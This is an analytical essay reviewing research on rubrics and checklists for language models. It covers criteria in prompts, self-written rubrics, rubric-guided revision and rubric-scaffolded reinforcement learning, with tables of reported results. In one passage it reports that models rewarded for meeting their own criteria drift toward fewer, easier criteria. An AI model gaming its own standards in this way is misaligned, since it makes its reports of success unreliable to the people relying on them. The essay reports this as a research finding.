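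This may not carry over well to writing, where a model given the criteria for a good essay still has to write it. A model that sorts messages into categories is doing a grader's job, and the definitions partly determine which answer is correct. The human coders presumably worked from the same definitions, so the labels are less independent than they look.

In *How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, Oshchepkov and Tommasel do test short pieces of writing, but no condition adds stated criteria. GPT-4.1-mini explained to users why a system had recommended a song or film. One prompt contained only the item and a line on how the system works, a second added the user's profile and history, and a third also told the model to write like a critic. For one music recommender, adding the profile and history raised the average score from 3.62 to 4.41 out of 5. Across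 the music recommenders, the instruction to write like a critic then raised persuasiveness by 0.30 but slightly lowered transparency.

One of the recommenders offered everyone the most popular items, so the user's tastes played no role in its recommendations. Context still raised the score of its music explanations from 2.53 to 4.05, and the part of the score for conveying the real reasoning rose from 1.96 to 3.52. The context gave the model more material for a convincing story, and the grader, the same GPT-4.1-mini, scored it higher. Blind grading is not enough if the grader can't check whether the output is true.

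*Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer* (Peng, 2026) compared three schemes for filling out a prompt, which ask for eight, six and five kinds of information. The schemes scored 4.93, 4.98 and 4.98 out of 5, respectively. The choice of scheme seems to matter little, although scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. The average gain over a one-sentence request was 0.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored lowest on those requests. The study did not control for prompt length.

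The closest any of these studies comes to a rubric in a writer's prompt is the work of Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*. They had models comment on paragraphs of student essays and compared the comments with those of the real instructors. Their score, F1, combines the share of the model's comments that match an instructor's with the share of the instructor's comments that the model found, giving partial credit for near matches. It is 1 for perfect agreement. The full prompt had a fixed format that allowed a single comment, a list of comment types such as praise or clarification, and the assignment with its grading rubric. The researchers then removed one part at a time:

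| F1 | GPT-5.1 | Qwen 72B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.277 | 0.254 |
| Without the one-comment format | 0.136 | 0.179 | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Without the comment types | 0.296 | 0.271 | 0.251 | 0.203 |
| Without the assignment and rubric | 0.288 | 0.285 | 0.278 | 0.268 |

The template matters most by far, but mainly because it stops the model from commenting too much. Two-thirds of the paragraphs had exactly one instructor comment, and the score penalises extra ones. Removing the assignment and rubric lowered the two larger models' scores by about 0.03 and didn't change the two small ones'. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues call the rubric "essentially neutral", but it described a good student essay, not good feedback, so it was context for the model writing the feedback. To test criteria, the prompt would have had to tell the model what makes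 a comment useful, such as pointing to a specific sentence and suggesting what the student can do about it.

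## Rubrics and checklists that the model writes for itself

A user who knows little about a task may not know which criteria to set, but can have the model write them. OpenAI recommended this when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Its *GPT-5 for Coding*, a short list of tips, includes a prompt for building an application from scratch. The prompt instructs the model to think deeply about what makes a "world-class one-shot web app", turn the answer into a rubric of five to seven categories, and keep the rubric hidden from the user. The model should then work on its solution internally, and start again if the result falls short of top marks in any category. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same advice from OpenAI's longer prompting guide for GPT-5.

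OpenAI says only that such instructions "can help", and gives no measurements. The prompt combines more thinking, a very high standard, a rubric and repeated attempts, so even a clear gain would not show that the rubric was responsible. It also seems to conflict with the previous tip on the list, in which OpenAI warns that firm language like "Be THOROUGH" can make GPT-5 overdo things.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* had already left out the advice, and instead has the model keep a list of steps and tick them off. *Using GPT-5.5* has the developer set the criteria by stating the expected outcome and what counts as success, then let the model choose how to get there. *Using GPT-5.6* favours shorter prompts and says they raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests. It adds that developers who pay for extra computation through its "pro mode" don't need to ask for harder thinking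 or several candidate answers. *Using GPT-6* notes that the model tends to test its code thoroughly unprompted, and *Using GPT-6.2* suggests asking for a final check that the work satisfies the request, but neither of these two guides mentions a self-written rubric. This is weak evidence that the technique became unnecessary, since the guides mostly address problems that OpenAI noticed in each model.

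### From an instruction to a checklist

Researchers had asked models to write their own criteria before OpenAI gave this advice. In 2024 Cook and colleagues introduced TICK, which Chen and colleagues describe as breaking each instruction into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In a variant called STICK, the model answers the questions about its own draft and then revises it. Human evaluators agreed with each other substantially more when they received the checklists.

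A request printed by Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, shows how this works and how it can fail. The user wants recommendations for writing a reflective essay on how life has changed since starting college. The reply must be in English, with all words capitalised, and no longer than 30 words. A model that Yu and colleagues had trained to reason freely before answering produced a 42-word passage in ordinary type, which began "College has transformed my life". A checklist drawn from the request would catch three faults:

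| Question | Draft | Revised reply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reply in English? | Yes | Yes |
| Is every word in capitals? | No | Yes |
| Is it 30 words or fewer? | No, 42 | Yes, 20 |
| Does it advise the user on writing the essay? | No, it reads like part of the essay | Yes |

A revised reply that passes could be "COMPARE ONE HABIT BEFORE AND AFTER STARTING COLLEGE. DESCRIBE THE MOMENT IT CHANGED. END WITH WHAT THE CHANGE TAUGHT YOU."

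The free-reasoning model's reasoning had included the first three of these questions and answered yes to all of them. Its checklist was sound but incomplete, and its marking was wrong. Another of their models, trained to write a rubric first, listed six criteria and met them with a 16-word reply in capitals. A checklist can also repeat a misreading of the prompt. If the model took "capitalize all your words" to mean capitalizing only the first letter of each word, it would write that into the checklist and then pass a reply that the user would reject.

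The same checklist can be used to select among drafts instead of guiding a revision. The model writes several drafts, scores each by the share of questions answered yes, and returns the highest-scoring one. With four questions there are only five possible scores, so ties are likely, and questions that every draft passes don't affect the choice. Selection also can't produce a good answer if all the drafts share a fault.

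### A test on programs that call tools

LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026), in *RubricRefine*, tested both uses on tasks in which a model writes a short program that calls several tools and passes results from one to the next. Many mistakes in such programs trigger no error message. In one example, the user wants a hotel with a gym but no pool, and the program passes "-pool" to a booking tool as if it were a valid preference. The program still runs, but it gives a wrong result.

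The model first writes a rubric for the specific task, using the request and the tools' documentation. The rubric covers whether the program picks the right tools, calls them with the right arguments, takes its values from real results or from the task, and returns output of the right form. The same model then marks its program from 1 to 10, explains each failure and revises, for at most five rounds. Only then does the program run, and it succeeds if it returns the known correct value. That makes the measure independent of the rubric. LeVine and colleagues ran ten trials for each method on each of seven models:

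| Share of tasks solved | Mean of seven models | o3-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single draft | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Revision after free-form self-criticism | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Revision after running the program | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Best of five drafts by the model's own rating | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Best of five drafts by its own rubric | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Revision with a fixed rubric | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
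| Revision with its own rubric | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Revision without a rubric had almost no benefit on average and made five of the seven models worse. Adding a fixed rubric to the same kind of loop raised the mean from 0.64 to 0.78, but much of that improvement may reflect the expertise of LeVine and colleagues, who had worked out which four kinds of error matter and written them into the prompts. Letting the model write a rubric for each task added another 0.08. This second gain is the better estimate of what self-written criteria contribute, because the writer's prompt already included the task and the documentation.

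For selecting among drafts, the model's own rubric was hardly better than the fixed one (0.69 against 0.68). Specific criteria plausibly matter more for revision, which uses the list of specific failures as instructions, than for selection, which uses only the total score. The models' leniency toward their own work doesn't seem to have hurt the results. The success rate was 0.86 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded GPT-4.1's programs and 0.85 when GPT-4.1 graded its own, although this check had only three trials.

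The benefit depended heavily on the task. On travel planning, where each call relies on earlier ones, the four OpenAI models gained 0.41 to 0.48. They gained nothing on a trading calculator, which mostly involved arithmetic. On a second benchmark, where most tasks need only one call, the method made no reliable difference to those models. The self-written rubrics sometimes did harm there by requiring specific calls that the dialogue didn't justify. The method is also slow. GPT-4.1 took 30 seconds per task, compared with about three seconds for running the program and revising.

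### How a rubric can help without adding information

A self-written rubric seems unable to tell the model anything. Write u for what the user wants. The model produces the rubric from the task and from what it learned in training, so for anyone who already has both,

p(u | task, rubric) = p(u | task).

The model can't learn from its own rubric that the travellers in the Europe request are vegetarians. At best, the rubric can include "the restaurants suit the travellers' diet", which might lead the model to ask about their diet or offer a range of restaurants. Any gain must therefore come from knowledge or prompt details that the model would not have used when answering directly.

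The equation describes an ideal reader who has already drawn every conclusion from the task, but a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it starts answering immediately, it has to choose the opening before it has worked out what the whole answer needs, and the opening then constrains the rest. If it writes criteria first, they are already in the text when it chooses the opening. People often do something similar when they jot down what an essay has to cover before writing it.

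Checking a draft against one narrow question may also be easier than satisfying every requirement while writing. The results on tool programs fit this well. The models had documentation on how to call each tool but still made mistakes, which they could find and repair once they had turned the documentation into separate checks.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much room there is for improvement. It tested 34 models on 1,000 hard problems in 11 domains, including law, mathematics and essay questions, and counted an answer as correct only if it met every item on a checklist that averaged ten items. When the models could revise up to four times with no guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while many others got slightly worse. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could see the full checklist, but not which items it had failed,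 it reached 70.7% after one revision and 75.8% after four. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can often fix their answers but can't identify what needs fixing.

If a model could write that checklist itself, the technique would be very useful, but the experiment doesn't show that it can. The researchers derived most of the checklists from reference answers, so some items probably contain part of the solution. The jump to 75.8% therefore reflects both knowledge the model had but didn't use and information it didn't have. Lee and colleagues didn't test a self-written checklist, which would have helped separate these two effects.

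Yu and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write rubrics for open-ended tasks that already had expert criteria. Its rubrics covered 31.5% of the expert criteria before further training and 43.6% after. About 71% of the trained model's criteria matched an expert one. A larger model would presumably cover more of the expert criteria. But partial coverage limits how much a rubric helps. When Lee and colleagues revealed only half of a checklist, the models fixed the items they had been shown and made little progress on the rest.

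A self-written rubric also inherits any errors in its source. LeVine and colleagues replaced the parameter names in the tools' documentation with incorrect generic ones such as "arg0". GPT-4o still solved 60% of the tasks without a rubric, but 42% with one, because it copied the wrong names into its criteria and then broke correct calls by trying to repair them.

The model also sets its own standard. OpenAI's prompt asks for top marks in every category, which are easiest to earn if the categories are undemanding. Yu and colleagues expected this problem when they rewarded a model for meeting its own criteria, so they added a reward for writing about ten of them. Without the added reward, the number of criteria on open-ended tasks fell from 8.3 to 4.5, and the share of expert criteria that the answers met fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. Prompting doesn't reward the model for meeting its criteria,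 so there is less pressure toward easy ones, but the model may still write them by default.

### Models that already reason before answering

Most leading models now reason at length before they answer and can already plan and check a draft, so a self-written rubric would probably add less for them, and perhaps nothing. But the college-essay example shows that a model reasoning freely can identify the right requirements and still fail to apply them.

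The table of tool programs includes one direct test of whether self-written rubrics help a model that already reasons before it answers. Revision with its own rubric raised o3-mini's success rate by 0.19, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason in this way. Compared with the fixed rubric, o3-mini's own rubric added 0.07, close to the average for all seven models. This is decent evidence against the view that self-written rubrics are redundant for every reasoning model, but o3-mini is an early and fairly small one. The method also gave it separate rounds of marking and revision, while OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5 asks the model to do everything in a single stretch of reasoning.

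Yu and colleagues compared a rubric with free reasoning more directly, by training three versions of Qwen3-8B. One answered at once, one reasoned step by step first, and one wrote a rubric first. All three learned their format from examples and then went through reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewarded answers that met a reference rubric. The table gives the average score on three tests of following instructions:

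| Average score | Direct answer | Free reasoning first | Own rubric first |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning from examples | 51.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.9 | 54.0 | 56.8 |

Yu and colleagues report a gain of 3.87 points over free reasoning, but for a version that was also rewarded for meeting its own rubric. When both approaches were rewarded using only the same reference rubrics, the difference was 2.8 points. They trained each version only once, so some of this could be chance, and before reinforcement learning the free-reasoning version was well ahead on one of the three tests (24.8 to 19.1). The rubric's advantage was larger on open-ended tasks scored against expert criteria (47.8% to 40.0%). Longer thinking doesn't explain the result, since the rubrics in the best version averaged 231 tokens, compared with 401 for the free reasoning.

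This supports the idea that a short planning stage is better spent on criteria than on unstructured thought. It is weaker evidence about models that reason for thousands of tokens, because Yu and colleagues switched off Qwen's built-in reasoning for the experiment. Their models were also trained to use rubrics, and models apparently have to learn to follow their own criteria. On one test, the rubric-first model scored 59 out of 100 on its own criteria after learning only from examples, and 69 after reinforcement learning.

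One version received rewards only for meeting its own rubric. Its answers scored slightly higher than those of the version trained on reference rubrics (57.2 against 56.8), but its rubrics were worse than the untrained model's for judging other answers. As with Rajasekaran's design criteria, wording can help a writer without being a good standard for a grader.

Reasoning models are not much better than others at improving their work unaided. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, four unguided revisions changed the scores of the commercial reasoning models by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason for longer improved its answers overall, but the later revisions still added little. DeepSeek-R1 used 70% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer and mostly confirmed that answer. A self-written rubric might help by directing the model to check specific requirements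 when it revises. It might also fail for the same reason the revisions did, if the model overlooks the same things when it writes the rubric.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) instead tested criteria that came from outside the model. The researchers gave a model 4,000 questions with known answers at successive stages of its training in reasoning. At each stage, they added criteria to the prompt after the words "Keep in mind the following criteria". As the model's own reasoning improved, the gain from the criteria stayed about the same. But some of the criteria concerned facts, and may have supplied information that the model could not have reached by reasoning.

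Some evidence suggests that explicit criteria matter less for stronger models. LeVine and colleagues removed one kind of check at a time from their prompts. Without the checks on choosing the right tool, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate fell by 0.16, while the stronger GPT-4o's fell by a statistically insignificant 0.01. Without the checks on arguments, their rates fell by 0.15 and 0.06, respectively. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best single drafts of the seven models, gained 0.05 when it wrote its own rubric instead of using the fixed one, but GPT-4.1 gained the same amount from a much lower starting point.

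These experiments don't test OpenAI's original advice. To test it, researchers would have to run a current model at a fixed level of reasoning effort, telling it in one prompt to write and apply a private rubric and in another to plan and check its work for about as long. People who hadn't seen the rubric would then compare the resulting applications. For most tasks the difference is probably small by now, since the model will often list the requirements anyway. A self-written rubric seems more likely to help when the prompt contains many details that are easy to overlook and easy to check one by one, as the tool documentation did.

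## Revising drafts against a rubric from a separate model

A rubric that a model writes for itself may omit what the model tends to overlook, so the criteria could instead come from a person or another model. In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) compared several such sources on writing tasks ranging from legal documents to advertising. In their main test, they introduced the criteria only after a first draft, so any gain combines the effects of the criteria and a second attempt.

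### From a writing request to a rubric

The method borrows from grounded theory, in which social scientists build categories from raw material such as interviews instead of starting from a fixed list. Here the only raw material is the writing request. A model lists 15 to 20 qualities that a reader could check, at least half of them specific to the request. Given a second prompt, the model merges overlapping items until five to eight remain. Given a further prompt, it writes a scale for each remaining quality, with five to eight levels worth two points each, from clear failure to full success.

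Suppose a user asks for a farewell speech for a retiring school caretaker. The long list might contain "mentions particular things he did", "includes anecdotes" and "avoids empty praise", which the second prompt could merge into "praises him through specific events". A speech would score lowest if its praise would fit any employee, and highest if it recalled several events that pupils remember. This criterion guides a writer much more than "is engaging", but if the request mentions no such events, it also encourages the writer to invent some.

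Zhao and colleagues prompted a model to rewrite existing requests with new subject matter and similar difficulty, then collected rubrics for about 19,000 requests. They trained a small model, RubricGen-4B, on the pairs of request and rubric. It produces a complete rubric in one call, whereas the staged method takes seven to ten.

### The revision test

The writing model first answered the request directly. A model then graded the draft on each criterion, with comments and suggestions, and the writing model rewrote the whole text. Zhao and colleagues call this self-improvement, which implies that the same model did the writing and the grading. The revision prompt contains the request, the draft and the review, but not the rubric, so when revising, the model gets the criteria only as advice about its draft.

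The table shows the results for three DeepSeek models, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rubrics came from RubricGen-4B, people, and two large Chinese models, LongCat-Flash-Chat and Kimi-K2.

| Writer | Direct answer | Human-curated rubric | LongCat's rubric | Kimi-K2's rubric | RubricGen-4B's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.745 | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.803 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.845 | 0.855 | 0.846 |
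| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.843 | 0.849 | 0.864 |

Texts revised with RubricGen-4B's rubrics scored 0.051 to 0.068 higher than the direct answers. The choice of rubric mattered less. RubricGen-4B's rubrics tied with the human-curated ones on V3 and beat them by 0.022 on V3.1 and 0.026 on V3.2-Exp. Kimi-K2's rubrics did slightly better than RubricGen-4B's on V3 and V3.1. For these models, machine-written rubrics were at least as useful as human-curated ones, and a small model could produce them.

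The scores come from *WritingBench*, a benchmark by Wu, Mei and colleagues. They had Claude 3.7 write five criteria for each of 1,000 requests, which human annotators then reviewed. They also trained a smaller model, the critic, on about 155,000 scores from Claude 3.7. The critic marks each criterion from 1 to 10, and the overall score is the average. Wu and colleagues report 84% agreement with human judgments, compared with 67% and 58% for two methods that use fixed criteria. When they scored three samples from each model, the standard deviation was at most 0.011 on the 0-to-1 scale. Gaps of 0.02 between rubrics are therefore probably more than noise, but the gap of 0.006 on V3 may not be.

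Zhao and colleagues kept the benchmark's criteria separate from the rubrics used for revision, which rules out the simplest kind of circularity, grading a text on the same rubric that guided its revision. However, both sets describe what a good response to the same request would contain, and both use a format of name, description and scale. Language models also wrote the benchmark's criteria and most of the revision rubrics. Two models asked what a good farewell speech needs will probably list many of the same criteria, so the critic may partly be grading the revised text on a paraphrase of the rubric that guided it. Agreement between two sources is some evidence that a criterion matters, but it is weaker evidence when both sources are language models, whether or not the critic is biased.

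The machine-written rubrics were weak on length. WritingBench separately scores criteria that concern length, such as keeping an executive summary to 500 words. Zhao and colleagues found that human-curated rubrics raised this score for all seven writing models they tested, while Kimi-K2's rubrics lowered it for four. DeepSeek-R1-0528, for example, fell from 0.837 to 0.794 on length even though its overall score rose from 0.829 to 0.842. This is probably because the prompt for writing the scales specifies more coverage and depth at each level, so a higher mark tends to require more text.

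### Revision without a rubric

The first version of *Writer-R1* includes a condition labelled "LLM-as-a-Judge", in which a model apparently assessed the draft without a constructed rubric before the revision. This condition is a better comparison than the direct answers. To two decimals, the three DeepSeek models scored 0.75, 0.79 and 0.79 in it, no better than when answering directly. None of the seven writers' scores differed from their direct-answer scores by more than 0.01.

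If both conditions allowed the same number of rounds, this comparison is good evidence that the criteria caused most of the improvement. It also agrees with the finding by Lee and colleagues that models hardly improve their answers when they revise without guidance. But it doesn't directly test RubricGen-4B. The rubric-guided scores in the comparison match those for human-curated rubrics on all seven writers, so the control seems to belong to the human-curated condition.

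*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect of revision alone. Its method learns a rubric from reviewers' margin comments on earlier documents. A model drafts a rubric from the comments, uses it to predict what the reviewer would say about particular passages, and corrects the rubric where the predictions are wrong. In one example, a rubric for research proposals grew from five items to nine, including a new one about literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

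Yoshida and colleagues then had Gemini 3.1 Pro revise documents for three rounds and counted how many more items of a reference rubric the documents met:

| Items gained | No rubric | First learned rubric | Refined rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six fields | 3.41 | 4.03 | 4.30 |
| Chemistry | 2.92 | 4.56 | 4.73 |
| Education | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Revising without a rubric produced 79% of the gain from revising with the refined rubric. The starting documents were deliberately poor, so they probably contained faults that any competent model would fix without a rubric, which may explain most of the contrast with *Writer-R1*. The refined rubric's advantage is also hard to interpret, because a model had written the reviewers' comments for these six fields from the reference rubric, so the learned rubric partly reconstructed the grader's own criteria.

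Even a direct complaint may help only a little when the flaw is easy to find. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that without feedback, GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fixed the issue in 48.5% of flawed responses to hard prompts, compared with 54.7% when it had a user's feedback.

### Transfer between models

A rubric is plain text written from the request, so any writer model can use it. RubricGen-4B's training data came from a Qwen model, so its success with DeepSeek models shows some transfer between families. But DeepSeek-V3, V3.1 and V3.2-Exp are successive releases in one line of models, so their similar gains are closer to one result than to three independent ones.

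The full test also included writers from other developers, whose results were less uniform. LongCat-Flash-Chat rose from 0.839 to 0.882 with human-curated rubrics, but only to 0.852 with rubrics from Kimi-K2 and 0.851 with its own. No machine-written rubrics, including RubricGen-4B's, matched the human-curated ones for this writer. Kimi-K2 rose from 0.859 to 0.885 with either human-curated rubrics or LongCat-Flash-Chat's, and to 0.870 with its own.

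A rubric from one model family can help a writer from another, though how well it replaces a human-curated rubric depends on the writer. Kimi-K2's result is consistent with outside criteria catching what a model overlooks, but LongCat gained no more from Kimi-K2's rubrics than from its own. Gains would probably be smaller for the strongest current models, since human-curated rubrics added 0.058 for DeepSeek-V3, which had the lowest direct score, and 0.026 for Kimi-K2, which had the highest.

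Zhao and colleagues also trained two writers, Writer-R1-4B and Writer-R1-8B, that receive RubricGen-4B's criteria before they start and write only one response. This is closer to a rubric in an ordinary prompt. The smaller writer's WritingBench scores show how much the quality of the rubrics mattered:

| Version of the 4B writer | Score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.681 |
| Trained on examples without rubrics | 0.725 |
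| Trained on examples with rubrics written in a single step | 0.719 |
| Trained on examples with rubrics from the staged method | 0.816 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

Rubrics that Qwen3-32B wrote in a single step were no better than none, while those from the staged method added 0.091. Four experts who read anonymised texts also scored the final version above the untrained model (0.708 against 0.546). However, the rubrics influenced the choice of training examples as well as the prompt at test time. The comparison doesn't include a writer trained with rubrics but working without one, so it can't show how much the criteria in the prompt contributed. On HelloBench, another benchmark of long texts, the final version scored 0.700 against the untrained model's 0.641, but its responses were also 23% longer.

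### A score, a reason and a suggested edit

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn each criterion into explicit advice. One trained model reads a question and a finished answer, then writes a rubric for that pair with about eight items, each scored from 0 to 5. Human raters found these rubrics more relevant than a fixed list of nine items (3.97 against 3.33 out of 5). Each rubric responds to the faults of a particular answer, so nobody could include it in the prompt for the first draft. For each item, a second trained model produces a score, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer.

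Suppose a model has to find the width of a rectangle that has an area of 28 and is 3 units longer than it is wide. The model solves the equation correctly and gives the width as "4 or −7".

| Part | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The answer respects every condition in the question. |
| Score and reason | 2 out of 5, because −7 solves the equation but can't be a width. |
| Suggested edit | Before the conclusion, add a step that rejects −7, and give 4 as the only answer. |

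A model given only the criterion still has to find the fault in its draft. Feedback that includes a reason locates the fault, and a suggested edit supplies part of the corrected answer. When a separate reviewer writes the suggestion, the quality of the revision therefore depends on both the reviewer and the writer, and a wrong suggestion could spoil a correct answer. In one setting of the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, the next prompt gives feedback on the items that the answer failed. A bare list of failed items would give more help than a criterion but less than a suggestion, since it narrows the search without saying what to change.

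To measure the effect of revision, GPT-5 scored the original and the rewritten answer on the same criterion:

| Share of answers | Improved | Unchanged | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGen, built on Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 20.1% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B without this training | 69.5% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-7B without this training | 56.7% | 15.9% | 27.4% |

Some of the unchanged answers probably had full marks already, because Du and colleagues made sure their data covered the whole range of quality. The untrained Qwen model, given the same criteria and output format, improved nearly as many answers as CriticGen. The main benefit of training was fewer harmful revisions. Mistral-7B made more than a quarter of its answers worse on the criterion it was trying to meet, so a rubric doesn't stop a weak model from doing harm when it revises.

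These figures may overstate how well CriticGen performs, because GPT-5 also wrote its training examples. Du and colleagues do not report results for revising without any criterion, so the table can't show how much the rubric itself helped.

Du and colleagues did test the value of advice, using a version of CriticGen built on a 4-billion-parameter model. When they trained it to rewrite directly from the criterion, it improved 62.4% of answers, compared with 73.5% when it first wrote a score, a reason and a suggestion. Leaving out only the suggestion gave 61.6%, and leaving out only the reason gave 60.5%, so neither helped without the other. They conclude that both the diagnosis and the plan for the edit are crucial, but it is odd that the suggestion didn't help on its own, since a specific edit should be useful even without an explanation. Each variant was trained separately, so differences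 in training may explain part of the pattern. The same model also wrote the advice and the new answer in one sequence, so the advice, like a self-written checklist, added no outside information.

The 6.7% figure probably understates the harm from revision. GPT-5 checked only the targeted criterion, so a rewrite that corrected the width but introduced a mistake elsewhere could still count as improved. Annotators for *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* had a separate category, regression, for cases like this, such as a revision that fixes the tone but makes the answer entirely incorrect. The risk also accumulates over repeated revisions. If a system revised answers for eight criteria in turn, with an independent 6.7% risk of harm each time, about 43% of answers would be harmed at least once.

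One safeguard is to keep the old draft unless the new one scores higher on the whole rubric. The procedure in the first version of *Writer-R1* does this by returning the best-scoring draft instead of the last. This safeguard protects only against damage that the rubric covers and the grader detects.

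## Rubrics shown during training and then withdrawn

Prompting and revision don't change the model, so the user has to supply the criteria again with every new task. A model trained first with the criteria and then without them might learn to meet them unprompted. Zhou and colleagues tested this with RuscaRL (Rubric-Scaffolded Reinforcement Learning), a method they released in August 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They call the temporary criteria "scaffolding", a term from educational psychology for help that a teacher gradually removes as the pupil improves.

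### Learning from eight answers to one question

RuscaRL builds on a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each training question, the model writes a group of G answers, here eight. A grader gives each answer a reward r, which in this case is its rubric score. Training then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

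Each update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. If seven answers earn 0.2 and one earns 0.8, the better answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If all eight earn 0.2, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, even though the grader has recorded which criteria the answers failed.

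Zhou and colleagues call this the exploration bottleneck, since the model can only learn from good answers it happens to write. One of their training rubrics gives 7 points for asking a nauseous user about symptoms and circumstances such as fever, medication and pregnancy. A weak model may almost never ask, but with that criterion in the prompt, it will probably do so in at least one of the eight answers, and the reward can then reinforce the behaviour.

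### The prompt and the schedule

The scaffolding prompt, described earlier, lists points to include and avoid, and describes any mention of them as "cheating". This ban matters more in training than in ordinary use. RuscaRL reinforces each answer as a reply to the question alone, although the model saw the criteria when writing it. If a high-scoring answer began "To meet the criteria above", training would teach the model to use that phrase with users who had supplied no criteria.

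The eight answers to a question get different amounts of help. Answer i sees the share

(G − i)/(G − 1) × f(t), with f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(125(t − 0.2))),

where t is the fraction of training completed. The first factor spreads the help across the group, and the second withdraws it over time. For a rubric with 14 criteria, the numbers after rounding are:

| Training completed | f(t) | Criteria shown for answers 1 to 8 |
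|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| 18% | 0.92 | 13, 11, 9, 7, 6, 4, 2, 0 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| 22% | 0.08 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 23% and later | below 0.03 | none |

The criteria are therefore withdrawn early and quite suddenly, and the model spends more than three-quarters of its training without them. Training makes five passes through the questions, so the model trains on each question about once with criteria and then four more times without.

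Showing different amounts of the rubric within a group keeps the answers varied, which the advantage formula requires. In a comparison on health questions, this graded scheme did better than showing the full rubric for none, half or all of the eight answers.

### Results on health questions

The main test was HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote specific criteria. Zhou and colleagues trained on 4,500 conversations and tested on 500 others. The table gives rubric scores as percentages. "Reward only" means that the grader used the rubric but it never appeared in the writer's prompt, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

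| Model | Before training | Reward only | Full rubric always in the prompt | RuscaRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base model) | 8.5 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2 | 49.6 | not tested | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 46.9 | 53.3 | not tested | 61.1 |

For the first model, the reward alone produced 28.6 of the 33.0 points gained, and the temporary criteria added 4.4. The criteria added 6.9 and 7.8 points for the two Qwen3 models. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, because Zhou and colleagues chose when and how quickly to withdraw the criteria by comparing scores on HealthBench itself. They report that RuscaRL stayed ahead over a wide range of settings, so tuning probably doesn't explain all of the advantage. The choice of grader mattered more than the temporary criteria. When a lighter model graded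 the training answers, RuscaRL's score fell from 56.4 to 48.9.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned answers it would rarely have written before. Zhou and colleagues measured how much more probable each test answer was under the trained model than under the original, averaged per token. The median ratio was 2.19 after RuscaRL and 1.46 after training on the reward alone. Scaffolding added less when the model had first learned from GPT-4.1's example answers. After that training, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model scored 56.9 with scaffolding and 55.5 without it, while the base model scored 35.4 with it and 36.5 without. This fits the idea that scaffolding mainly helps a model find good answers, since the examples had already supplied some.

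### Why permanent display did worst

The 36.8 is hard to interpret without knowing whether the models saw criteria during the test. Zhou and colleagues don't specify the test prompts, but they describe their goal as a model that works without scaffolding. The scores also suggest that the models were tested without the rubric. If the test prompts had contained it, the model that always trained with it should have had an advantage, yet it came last of the three.

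Showing the rubric throughout training trains the model to answer with the rubric in its prompt, but the test leaves the rubric out. The model can earn its training reward by reading the criteria and covering each one, without learning which questions call for which points. The mistakes it would make without the rubric also rarely appear in the answers sampled during training, so training has little chance to discourage them. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that prolonged scaffolding makes the model overfit to the guidance. They don't report how a model trained with the rubric always shown performs when the rubric is in its prompt, and it might do very well.

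Showing the rubric throughout training didn't produce the lowest score on every test. With the base model, it beat the reward alone on WritingBench (43.4 to 40.1) and on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam (60.3 to 48.2). Dependence on the displayed rubric is clearest on HealthBench, the test most like the training.

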